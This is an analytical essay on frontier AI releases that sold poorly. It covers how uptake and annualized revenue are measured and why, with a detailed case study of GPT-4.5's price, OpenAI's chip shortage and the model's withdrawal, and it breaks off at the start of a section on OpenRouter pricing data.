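# Frontier AI releases that produced little commercial uptake

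## How AI releases earn money, and why forecasters watch the result

A frontier AI release is the launch of a model or product at or near the highest level of ability on sale at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, put out several a year and charge for their use. Uptake is how much people use and pay for a release after launch, measured in users, subscriptions, revenue or tokens, the small units of text by which companies meter use. Sales have mostly risen as models have improved. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number*, by the Epoch AI researchers You and Bye (2026). But some releases that advanced the state of the art, or that their makers presented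 as doing so, brought in little money or less than their makers had planned for.

Most of the evidence comes from five OpenAI releases. In December 2024 OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription to its chatbot. In January 2025 it released Operator, a computer-use agent that operates a web browser for its user by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model that OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* calls a research preview. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which brought Operator's abilities into ChatGPT. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 in two versions, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a frontier model for the hardest projects and an efficient one for everyday work. Because all five releases come from one company, with one sales operation and overlapping customers,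 they are less independent as evidence than releases from five companies would be.

### Tokens and subscriptions

Developers reach a model through an application programming interface, or API. Their software sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back, and the company bills them for both. The unit of billing is the token, roughly three quarters of an English word, and companies quote prices per million tokens. OpenAI now bills some large firms in the same way for their employees' use of ChatGPT, and the rate card that OpenAI publishes for those contracts gives the formula:

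charge in dollars = (N₁ × P₁ + N₂ × P₂ + N₃ × P₃) ÷ 1,000,000

N₁ is the number of new tokens the customer sends, N₂ the number of cached tokens and N₃ the number of tokens the model writes, and each P is the price per million tokens of that kind. Cached tokens come from text that the system has processed recently and can reuse, so they are billed at a discount. Suppose someone asks GPT-6 Astra, the top general model on that card, to summarize a 30,000-word report in 1,500 words. The report is about 40,000 tokens, which cost 40 cents at $10 per million, and the summary is about 2,000 tokens, which cost 10 cents at $50 per million. The same job would cost 10 cents in total with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same family, and half a cent with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest.

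The price of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a user who asks for more effort usually pays for more tokens at the same rate. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the programmer Willison (2026) tried several effort settings when asking GPT-6.2 Astra to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost about 12 cents at the "high" setting and 89 cents at the maximum.

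A subscriber instead pays a flat monthly fee for a usage allowance, which may be generous or nominally unlimited. OpenAI introduced its first subscription, ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month in February 2023, and chose the price without much research. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (2025) that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled that the company tested $20 and $42, found that people thought $42 was a little too much, and chose $20. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising on its free plan and on Go, a low-priced plan, while keeping its more expensive plans free of ads.

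Token revenue responds to a new model faster than subscription revenue does, because customers pay for each request. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it in consumption-based fees from business customers, and that many of its contracts let those customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If such customers dislike a model, the seller's revenue can fall within weeks, whereas subscribers who have lost interest may keep paying for months out of inertia. When a company adds a new model to an existing plan, subscribers pay the same price however much they use it, so a release can be popular and add almost nothing to revenue.

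### Models and products

A model is the trained system that takes in text or images and produces a response. A product is what the customer uses, which includes the model, a screen to type into, tools such as web search, connections to other software, usage limits and a price. One model is usually part of several products. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra as "GPT-6 Pro" in its chat window, and also in its coding tool Codex, in add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and in a version for lawyers. Customers may adopt the coding tool and ignore the spreadsheet add-in, even though both use the same model.

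The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers had been able to buy access to its predecessor, GPT-3, since 2020. GPT-3 was a niche product that earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year, according to You and Bye, who put OpenAI's reported revenue for all of 2022 at $28 million. ChatGPT added a chat window to a model from the same line, and OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $1 billion during 2023. The comparison isn't clean, because the first ChatGPT used an improved model and the much stronger GPT-4 arrived within four months. Still, anyone who had judged the GPT-3 line by its 2021 sales would have missed most of the demand that soon followed.

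### Why forecasters watch revenue

Here, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work, usually expressed as a probability distribution. A forecaster might give a 15% chance that this happens by 2029, a 50% chance that it happens by 2035, and a 10% chance that it happens after 2060. Forecasters then shift probability towards earlier or later years as new evidence arrives.

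Much of that evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, but developers can game them by training a model on problems that closely resemble the test or by publishing only the scores that flatter it. Revenue is harder to inflate, because customers are spending their own money and can stop paying. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay on AI forecasting, answers the charge that AI sales are hype by arguing that talk of a bubble has more force against valuations and investments than against consumption, since people who use AI day to day are unlikely to be mistaken about its value. That seems right for a programmer who renews a subscription every month, but the argument is weaker for a firm that buys a thousand licences as an experiment, because the person who signs the contract may never use the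 product.

Very high revenue is also more informative than a very high benchmark score. AI revenue comparable to the output of the world economy would mean that AI was doing a very large share of the world's work, whereas a score of 100% only means that a model has exhausted the benchmark. Current AI revenue is around a thousandth of the world economy, according to You and Bye. If it tripled every year, it would grow 729-fold in six years, which would close most of the gap. They call this extrapolation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. Their point is that either AI revenue growth will slow within about six years, as companies' growth normally does when they get larger, or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

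They also distinguish revenue growth that comes from progress, as models get better, from growth that comes from diffusion, as more people adopt existing models. If progress stopped tomorrow, they expect that revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while through diffusion alone. Revenue therefore partly reflects what models could do some time ago. It also tends to grow in bursts. One explanation You and Bye offer for the 2026 surge is that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter. If sales depend on thresholds like this one, a model that falls just short of the next threshold could be a real advance and still find few new buyers.

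Customers' payments are hard to fake, but outsiders' estimates of the total can be badly wrong. OpenAI is privately held, and annualized revenue is an informal measure that can be extrapolated from a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Forlini, who reported the company's slowdown in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Two months earlier, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) had put the figure at $50 billion.

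### From low revenue to low capability

If rising revenue is evidence that AI is becoming more useful, a release that earns little looks like evidence in the other direction. The argument has three steps:

1. Buyers pay for useful work.
2. A more capable model does more useful work.
3. So a release that earns little was less capable than it looked.

A forecaster who accepts all of this would move their timeline later after a commercial failure. Customers, who had more at stake than the people running the benchmarks, found only a small advance where the benchmarks had suggested a large one.

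In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that the company's business model should scale with the value its AI delivers, and that spending on the API grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". This overstates how closely billing follows value. Under the formula above, customers pay for tokens, and they pay the same whether the summary is excellent or useless. Customers do eventually stop buying useless summaries, so payment is loosely linked to value. But someone who would gladly have paid $20 for the summary pays only the going rate of 50 cents. Revenue therefore gives a rough minimum for the value that buyers expect, and the true value may be many times higher.

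The second step depends on what people want done. A model that has improved at graduate-level physics is no more useful than its predecessor to someone who wants a polite email to a landlord. If a company's older model already handled most customers' requests well, most of those customers will be indifferent to even a large gain in capability.

The conclusion then also assumes that nothing other than capability held sales back, which the three steps don't mention. High revenue is fairly direct evidence of usefulness, because people rarely keep paying for something that does nothing for them, but low revenue has many more possible causes.

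### Six explanations for a weak response

The argument assumes that limited capability explains the low uptake. The model cannot do the work buyers hoped for, however often they try. For example, a tenant might ask it to check a lease against local housing law, and it would miss the same illegal clause on every attempt. A lower price or more patience would not help.

Price can turn buyers away from a model that does the work well. For example, a shop owner might keep a cheap model even though an expensive one writes slightly better replies to customers, because the customers don't notice the difference.

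An unreliable system can do a task but fails too often to be left unsupervised. If an assistant books a train for the wrong day one time in ten, its user has to check every booking, which takes about as long as making one.

When integration is slow, the technology works but its users have not yet changed how they work to take advantage of it. An insurer may have a model that reads claim forms accurately, while the forms sit in a database from the 1990s and the legal department wants a year to approve the change. OpenAI's CFO, Sarah Friar, uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI can already do and the value that organizations get from it. Estrada, in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (2026), quotes her saying that the heaviest users draw on seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user. Friar has an obvious interest in the view that her company's products are better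 than their sales indicate. The same sevenfold difference would also appear if the tools suited a minority of jobs, such as programming, and did much less for everyone else.

Discussions of weak releases often leave out computing capacity. Every response takes time on scarce chips, and a company that is short of them has to ration access or slow the service down, which can send paying customers elsewhere. Friar reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, and she believes that more capacity would have brought faster adoption. The similar growth rates could also mean that demand came first and the company bought chips to meet it, and Friar writes that at times capacity has run ahead of usage.

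The other neglected explanation for weak sales is that a competitor has a better model. A programmer might try a new release, agree that it beats last year's, and still go back to a competitor's that is better still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks something like this happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue rose 45% over three months, which was slow by its own standards, and he attributes this to a period when its models compared less well with others in practical use. He also mentions customers' trouble with Anthropic's data-retention terms and claims of a seasonal dip, so other causes could have contributed. This explanation nearly reverses the original argument about timelines, because if a release sells badly when a competitor has a stronger model, the state of the art is further along than that release suggests.

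In practice the six overlap. A company short of chips may raise its price to reduce demand, and its customers will then complain about the price. Someone who gives up on an agent after two failed bookings doesn't know whether it would have succeeded on the third.

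## Establishing that uptake was weak

Before choosing between these explanations, an analyst has to establish that the release sold badly. This means deciding, ideally in this order, what to measure, what to compare it with, when to measure it, and how to separate the release from everything else the company sells. A different choice at any step can make the same launch look like a success or a failure.

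### What to measure

User counts give someone who asked one question the same weight as a firm that runs its whole help desk on the model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied firms that buy models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. By mid-2025, nearly half of the firms used more than one model in a given month, but most of those still relied on a single model for over 90% of their usage. The economists think the firms were mostly experimenting with the others. Thousands of firms could therefore use a new model for very little of their work.

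Token counts measure how heavily customers use a model, but a model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens than a terse one for the same job. Token counts also don't account for price. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open-source model, which anyone can download and run, and found that a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. At that rate, a seller who cut its price by 10% would see its tokens rise by about 12% and its revenue by about 1%. They expect the market as a whole to respond less, because a cheap seller gains partly at other sellers' expense. In that case, a general price cut would raise token use and lower revenue. The same test is hard to run on individual closed models because their prices seldom change, a problem that Lisk (2026) had to work around in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter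 Market*.

Revenue is the most direct measure of a commercial result, but outsiders rarely see it for a single model. It is also a poor measure of uptake when the company has added the model to an existing subscription at no extra charge. Retention, the share of a release's first users who are still using it weeks or months later, helps in that case because it separates people who kept using the model from those who only tried it. A high retention rate can mislead, though, when the first users were few and keen. A product that keeps 80% of its first 1,000 users has 800 left, while one that keeps 20% of 100,000 has 20,000.

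### What to compare it with

The company's own target is an attractive yardstick because it reflects what the best-informed people expected. But outsiders usually learn of it through leaks, and a company may set its targets high to impress investors or motivate staff. OpenAI missed an internal revenue target for the first quarter of 2026 and had earlier missed a goal of one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. Despite these misses, OpenAI grew very fast, with annualized revenue rising from $20 billion at the start of 2026 to almost $50 billion in September.

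Comparing a release with its predecessors avoids that problem, but the market may have changed size in between. Much of the public evidence on this comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to most companies' models through a single connection, and which also supplied the data for *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from about 12 billion tokens in early 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026. A model launched in 2026 could attract a hundred times as many tokens as its 2024 predecessor and still have a much smaller share of the market.

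Market share corrects for growth but can make a product that still sells well look like it is failing. Zhang and colleagues found that the median frontier model keeps only about 4% of its early revenue share a year later. Over that year the marketplace's revenue grows about twelvefold, and a typical frontier model that is still on sale earns nearly as much as it did at first. On a narrower definition of "frontier", its revenue falls by 39%, which is still far less than the fall in share.

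Comparing a model's uptake with that of its rivals is fair only if they sell something similar on similar terms. When xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast coding model, in August 2025, it gained a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week. But it was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app, so that share is weak evidence of what anyone would have paid. The most capable models also tend to have modest token counts even when nothing has gone wrong. Demirer and colleagues report that in December 2025, about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored roughly 0.6 or less on a benchmark index where the best model scored above 0.7. An expensive frontier model that ranks below a cheap one in tokens may therefore have normal uptake for a model of its kind.

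### When to look

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that developers' use of new models on OpenRouter rose quickly and settled within weeks.

If that holds more widely, an analyst should distrust the first few days but doesn't need to wait a year. But a model's share doesn't stay settled. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier models on OpenRouter for up to a year, starting in each model's fourth week to skip the period when developers are still connecting it to their software. The median model had lost half its revenue share twelve weeks after that starting point and three quarters after twenty weeks. An analyst who waits six months will therefore find that almost every release has faded, including the successful ones.

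The decline also depends on what people use the model for. A frontier model's share of programming tokens halves in about nine weeks and its share of role-play tokens in about seven months, while its share of translation tokens doesn't decline. The second and third months after launch look like a reasonable time to judge uptake of a general model sold to developers. That may be too early for large firms, which are mostly absent from OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues expect them to switch more slowly because they have tested and approved specific models for specific jobs.

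Comparing uptake in the weeks before and after a model's official release date understates the effect of the release when some customers have already switched to an early version. For example, Google offered an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with usage limits, about ten days before the full launch. OpenAI put GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter for free under the name "Optimus Alpha" before announcing it.

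### New use and replaced use

Fradkin also found that launches differ in where their use comes from. Some models mostly take use from existing models (substitution), while others mostly bring in new use (market expansion). The 2025 paper by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, which supersedes Fradkin's earlier study, examines six launches on OpenRouter, comparing the use of leading models in the 20 days before and after each release.

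Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest case of substitution. Anthropic released it on 24 February 2025, and use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, immediately fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly changed. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model that was not at the frontier, on 5 February. After its release, no other leading model lost much use, and total tokens on OpenRouter rose along with use of the new model, which suggests market expansion. Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to classify. It gained ground gradually while growth in Claude 3.7 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek levelled off, but there was no sudden break at launch to suggest substitution.

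The evidence for expansion is weaker than the evidence for substitution. Customers did not get access to the new models at random, so the economists had to assume that nothing else disturbed the market at the same time. A large developer joining OpenRouter that week would look like market expansion, and so would a customer who switched to OpenRouter from buying directly from Google, although Google would have gained nothing. Total token use also did not jump unusually at most major launches. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, and its price may explain much of that jump. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies that build apps, so we cannot infer from these data how ChatGPT subscribers behave.

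Zhang and colleagues also find a much larger role for rivals. They estimate that newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the revenue share a frontier model loses over its life, and that its own company's successors take between a tenth and a third. (The ranges come from different estimates, so they need not add up to 100%.) This need not contradict the Claude result, because the two studies measure different things. The launch study tests for a sudden change within 20 days, and a rival may need months to win customers over. Share can also fall without anyone leaving. If a model keeps its 100 customers in a market of 200 while a rival brings in 200 new ones, the model's share of customers drops from a half to a quarter. New customers can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues find the same loss of share within individual apps.

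After a model shuts down, every request to it fails and developers must move to another, so use of a successor can jump even if nobody prefers it. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1 and several other old models to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software developers cope with such deadlines. When older models remain available, customers often keep using them. *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech's account of a workshop where Fradkin presented the later findings, describes it as surprising that this happens even on OpenRouter, where switching is easy.

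### A popular model that adds no revenue

Because of substitution, heavy use of a new model is compatible with no extra income at all. The amount that matters to the company is:

added revenue = revenue from the new model − revenue its older models lose because of the release

Suppose a company's only model handles 1,000 billion tokens a month at $5 per million, which brings in $5 million. The company launches a better model at the same price, and within two months the new model is handling 800 billion tokens. The result depends on where those tokens came from:

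| Source of the new model's tokens | Old model's revenue | New model's revenue | Total | Added revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the old model | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Half from the old model, half from elsewhere | $3 million | $4 million | $7 million | $2 million |
| All from elsewhere | $5 million | $4 million | $9 million | $4 million |

The new model's figures alone would make all three launches look equally successful. In the first case, the company would have lost money by pricing the new model any lower. At $4 per million tokens, for example, its total revenue would have fallen to $4.2 million.

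The first launch may still have been worthwhile, because customers might have started leaving for a rival without it. If a rival would otherwise have taken 200 billion of the old model's tokens, revenue would have dropped to $4 million, so the launch saved the company $1 million a month. Comparing revenue before and after the launch would not show this saving. In a market where a frontier model loses half its share in a few months, a release that merely keeps revenue steady may have prevented a large loss.

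### How annualized revenue is calculated

When a company doesn't publish sales for each model, commentators often judge a release by the company's total revenue, usually annualized. The simplest way to annualize revenue is to multiply one month's revenue by twelve. A company that earned $4.1 billion in September would have annualized revenue of about $49 billion, even if it had never earned that much in a year.

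Multiplying one month's revenue by 12 magnifies differences in the length of months. A company that earns $100 million every day takes in $2.8 billion in a 28-day February and $3.1 billion in March, so its annualized revenue appears to rise from $33.6 billion to $37.2 billion even though its daily revenue hasn't changed. A release late in the month can also look weaker than it is. If a new model raises daily revenue by 10% for the last ten days of a 30-day month, that month's figure rises by only about 3%.

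Companies also disagree about which sales to count. On 29 September 2026, Mills reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. Nine days later the figure was almost $50 billion, though OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of business. Sources told Mills that the higher number was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's.

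Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they count sales through partners, such as the cloud companies that resell AI models. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods can comply with accounting rules. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that the choice depends largely on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Reports differ on the details of OpenAI's method, and KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, says that OpenAI excludes all sales through partners such as Amazon and Google.

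The choice makes a fairly small difference for Anthropic. According to the Reuters story, Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its 2025 revenue. Leaving out the partners' cut would therefore lower its total by about 8%, in line with the 6–10% that a source gave Axios. OpenAI's adjustment was much larger, a 40% increase from $50 billion to $70 billion. A 16% cut could account for that $20 billion gap only if partners had sold $125 billion of OpenAI's services, which is more than the whole adjusted total. So if partner sales explain the gap, OpenAI's usual figure must leave out much more than 16% of them.

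This problem affects growth rates less, as long as the method stays the same. Mills reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that OpenAI put growth over the quarter at 77% when it gave investors the lower figure. Growth of 77% to $50 billion implies annualized revenue of about $28 billion at the start of the quarter. OpenAI's actual revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, so the lower figures fit together well.

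Mixing the two methods would seriously distort an assessment of GPT-6.2. Forlini reported that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion. The correct comparison is with September's $50 billion, which shows no growth, while comparing it with September's $70 billion would wrongly suggest a fall of nearly 30% around the time of the release. Even the correct comparison covers the whole company, so losses elsewhere could have offset gains from a successful model.

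### A checklist for calling a release a commercial miss

An analyst can reasonably call a release a miss if it still falls short after these checks, but should withhold judgment if the data for an important check are missing.

1. Find a figure for the release itself, preferably revenue. The company's total is weak evidence about one model.
2. State the yardstick. If it is a leaked internal target, look for a second one, such as how earlier releases did at the same age.
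3. Compare like with like: paid use with paid use, models of similar price and purpose, and revenue figures that treat partner sales in the same way.
4. For models sold to developers, look at the second and third months. Allow longer for large firms.
5. Subtract the revenue that the company's older models lost to the new one, then estimate what they would have lost to rivals anyway.
6. Look for anything else that could have moved the numbers at the same time, such as a free trial, the shutdown of an old model or a change to the default model in an app.

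## Testing whether price was the obstacle: GPT-4.5

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it charged developers 15 to 30 times as much as for GPT-4o, its main general model at the time, according to Fortune (2025). It stopped selling them the model four and a half months later. GPT-4.5 is therefore the obvious case for testing whether a high price can explain weak uptake. But OpenAI published no usage or revenue figures for the model, and it was short of chips at launch, so an analyst has to separate what customers wanted from what OpenAI was willing to supply.

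### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and to developers on any paid API plan. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as OpenAI's largest model yet. Most of its gains came from a bigger round of pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Unlike OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, it did not reason at length before answering. The announcement also warned developers that OpenAI might not keep the model in the API because it needed so much computing power.

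On 14 April, 46 days later, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* explains that GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks, and much cheaper and faster. A spokesperson gave TechCrunch another reason, in a story reprinted by Ammon News, saying that OpenAI was withdrawing GPT-4.5 "to prioritize building future models". This second reason concerns what else OpenAI could do with its chips and staff, and would apply even if customers loved the model.

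When OpenAI reminded developers in June that it was withdrawing GPT-4.5, a co-founder of the monitoring company Raindrop.AI called the withdrawal "tragic" and said GPT-4.5 was one of two models used there daily, VentureBeat (2025) reported. In a 2025 thread about the withdrawal on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer suggested doubling the price, and others also offered to pay more. But another was already hesitating to use GPT-4.5 because of the cost, and a third mentioned that OpenAI had been giving developers $75 worth of free tokens a day in return for their prompts. Some of the enthusiasm may therefore have come from people who were not paying full price. A few dozen forum posts can show that GPT-4.5 had devoted users, but they are too small a sample to show that it had many.

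GPT-4.5 was available on at least one ChatGPT plan for 16 months, more than three times as long as in the API, although accounts of when it was removed conflict. Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's release notes of 7 August 2025, which listed it among the models to be removed when GPT-5 launched. A week later, VentureBeat reported that Pro subscribers still had it and that other subscribers did not because it was so expensive to run. AI Toolbox's *When Was ChatGPT 4.5 Retired?* reconciles these accounts by explaining that the cheaper Plus and Team plans lost the model in August 2025, while Pro kept it as a "legacy" option. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* then announced its retirement for 27 June 2026, but OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives the actual date as 26 June.

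### What the extra money bought

At launch, GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o. Whether it was better than o3-mini, a small reasoning model, depended on the task. OpenAI reported these scores:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
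| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Paid freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 answered more factual questions correctly than o3-mini and made up fewer facts, but o3-mini was far better at mathematics. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* cites an outside test in which GPT-4.5 solved 45% of a set of coding exercises, nearly double GPT-4o's score but below the scores of o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.

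OpenAI also promoted the model's conversation and writing, which these tests barely measure. The company's human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to those of GPT-4o, which cost a small fraction as much, between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. Two identical models would score 50%, so the advantage was modest.

GPT-4.1 was a closer match to GPT-4.5 than the withdrawal notice might suggest. OpenAI's announcement has 24 rows of scores for both models. GPT-4.5 is ahead in 16, GPT-4.1 in seven, and they tie in one. Six of GPT-4.5's leads are smaller than one percentage point, and some rows are variants of the same test, so the count overstates its advantage. GPT-4.5 did better at following difficult instructions (54.0% to 49.1%) and at tracing connections through long inputs (72.3% to 61.7% on one such test), while GPT-4.1 did much better at repairing software (54.6%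 to 38.0%). Michelle Pokrass, who led the OpenAI team behind GPT-4.1, acknowledged in Latent Space's *GPT 4.1* (2025) that it did not beat GPT-4.5 on every test, but said most developers could use it for much of what they had been doing with GPT-4.5.

### The price of one call

OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 cost $2 and $8. Suppose a developer sends 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, and gets 1,000 back:

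| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 input tokens | $0.75 | $0.02 |
| 1,000 output tokens | $0.15 | $0.008 |
| Total | $0.90 | $0.028 |

GPT-4.5 costs about 32 times as much as GPT-4.1. Caching increases the ratio because OpenAI discounted cached input by 50% for GPT-4.5 and 75% for GPT-4.1. If all the input is cached, the call costs 52.5 cents with GPT-4.5 and 1.3 cents with GPT-4.1, a ratio of about 40. Before GPT-4.1 came out, the natural comparison was GPT-4o, which at Fortune's ratios would have cost between 3 and 6 cents for the same call without caching.

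To justify the price, GPT-4.5's answer has to be worth at least 87 cents more than GPT-4.1's. One way to estimate this is to ask how much a wrong answer costs. If GPT-4.5 succeeds with probability *p*, GPT-4.1 succeeds with probability *q*, and each failure costs the buyer *L* dollars, GPT-4.5 is worth buying when:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* ≥ $0.872

On OpenAI's test of difficult instructions, GPT-4.5's success rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. For a buyer whose work resembled that test, GPT-4.5 would be worth its higher price only if each failure cost at least $17.80. That threshold falls to $8.20 with GPT-4.5's 10.6-point lead on long inputs, and rises to about $145 with a lead of 0.6 points, as on several of the tests. GPT-4.1 did better at repairing software, so no cost of failure would justify using GPT-4.5 for that work.

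These thresholds are low for some professional work. If a worker costs $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute, GPT-4.5 only had to save 52 seconds more than GPT-4.1 to justify its higher price. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, similarly argued in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that an expensive model can still be far cheaper than having people do the work. But most API calls are worth far less. A shop whose chatbot answers a million customer questions a month at this length would pay $900,000 with GPT-4.5 and $28,000 with GPT-4.1.

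Buyers also don't have to choose one model for everything. For 90 cents, a developer could ask GPT-4.1 the same question 32 times, which is attractive if software can check the answers and pick a correct one. Or the developer could use GPT-4.1 by default and send only the hardest 5% of calls to GPT-4.5, at an average cost of about 7 cents per call. A developer who did this would value GPT-4.5 highly for those hard calls, but would appear in OpenAI's records as a customer who hardly uses it.

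### A shortage of chips

OpenAI had wanted to give GPT-4.5 to Plus and Pro subscribers on the same day. Altman said it could not because "we've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models, Quartz reported. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025), he called the model "giant" and "expensive", and promised to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then open the model to Plus subscribers.

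When capacity is limited, usage is the smaller of what customers want at the current price and what the company can supply. If the company can supply 20 billion tokens a week, outsiders see usage of 20 billion whether customers want 50 billion or 500 billion. Usage during a shortage therefore gives a minimum for demand but little information about the maximum. It measures demand accurately only when there is spare capacity.

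The shortage meant that ChatGPT subscribers had to wait for GPT-4.5, but developers could buy access from the first day. OpenAI's limits on individual developers were fairly generous. The lowest paid tier allowed 125,000 tokens a minute, enough for 11 of the calls in the example. The highest allowed 2 million, and a customer using all of them would spend nearly $10,000 an hour. A typical developer would have run out of money well before reaching the limit. OpenAI therefore seems to have controlled API demand mostly through the price, and it may have intended use to be low.

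The warning at launch probably reduced demand as well, because a cautious developer would not do the work of connecting a product to a model that might soon disappear. OpenAI now advises customers against using preview models for critical business software unless they can switch quickly, and says it may withdraw such models with as little as two weeks' notice. GPT-4.5 was only ever offered in the API as a preview. Its successor, GPT-4.1, was a full release that developers will have had for 21 months when it shuts down in January 2027.

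OpenAI could also have had good reason to withdraw GPT-4.5 even if many customers wanted it. Suppose a group of chips earns $1,000 an hour running GPT-4.5 and could earn $1,500 an hour running cheaper models. The company would then earn more by switching. It might also withdraw GPT-4.5 if it needed the chips to train its next model. One forum user paraphrased Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive who helped present GPT-4.1, as saying that the company needed its GPUs back. This fits with Altman's account of the shortage and the spokesperson's remark about future models. The analyst Chandrasekaran, quoted by TechTarget, also suspected a shortage of computing power when OpenAI at first offered GPT-4.1 only through the API.

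OpenAI was willing to sell expensive models. In March 2025 it began offering o1-pro to developers at $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. It could have tried charging more for GPT-4.5 too, to find out whether the developers on its forum meant what they had written. Perhaps it expected too few of them to pay, or perhaps no plausible price would have matched the value of the chips in other uses. OpenAI's public statements don't show which explanation is right.

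The short sales period also left little time to measure uptake. Fradkin found that use of new models settles within weeks, which suggests measuring uptake in the second and third months. But OpenAI announced the withdrawal in the middle of the second month, which gave developers a reason to leave unrelated to price or quality. Even complete data would cover only about six weeks of sales unaffected by the announcement. The nearest thing to a public usage figure is OpenAI's remark in May 2026 that it was retiring older models "with limited usage" from ChatGPT. By then GPT-4.5 was 15 months old, and subscribers could reach it only through their settings.

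### Price and use on OpenRouter

There is no sales data for GPT-4.5, so the best available evidence about price comes from other models. The largest public source is *State of AI*, in which researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter's marketplace. They could see details of each request, such as the model, the time and the number of tokens, but not what people wrote. Their price analysis covers the 13 months to November 2025 and uses the average price customers paid per million tokens, including caching discounts, rather than the list price.

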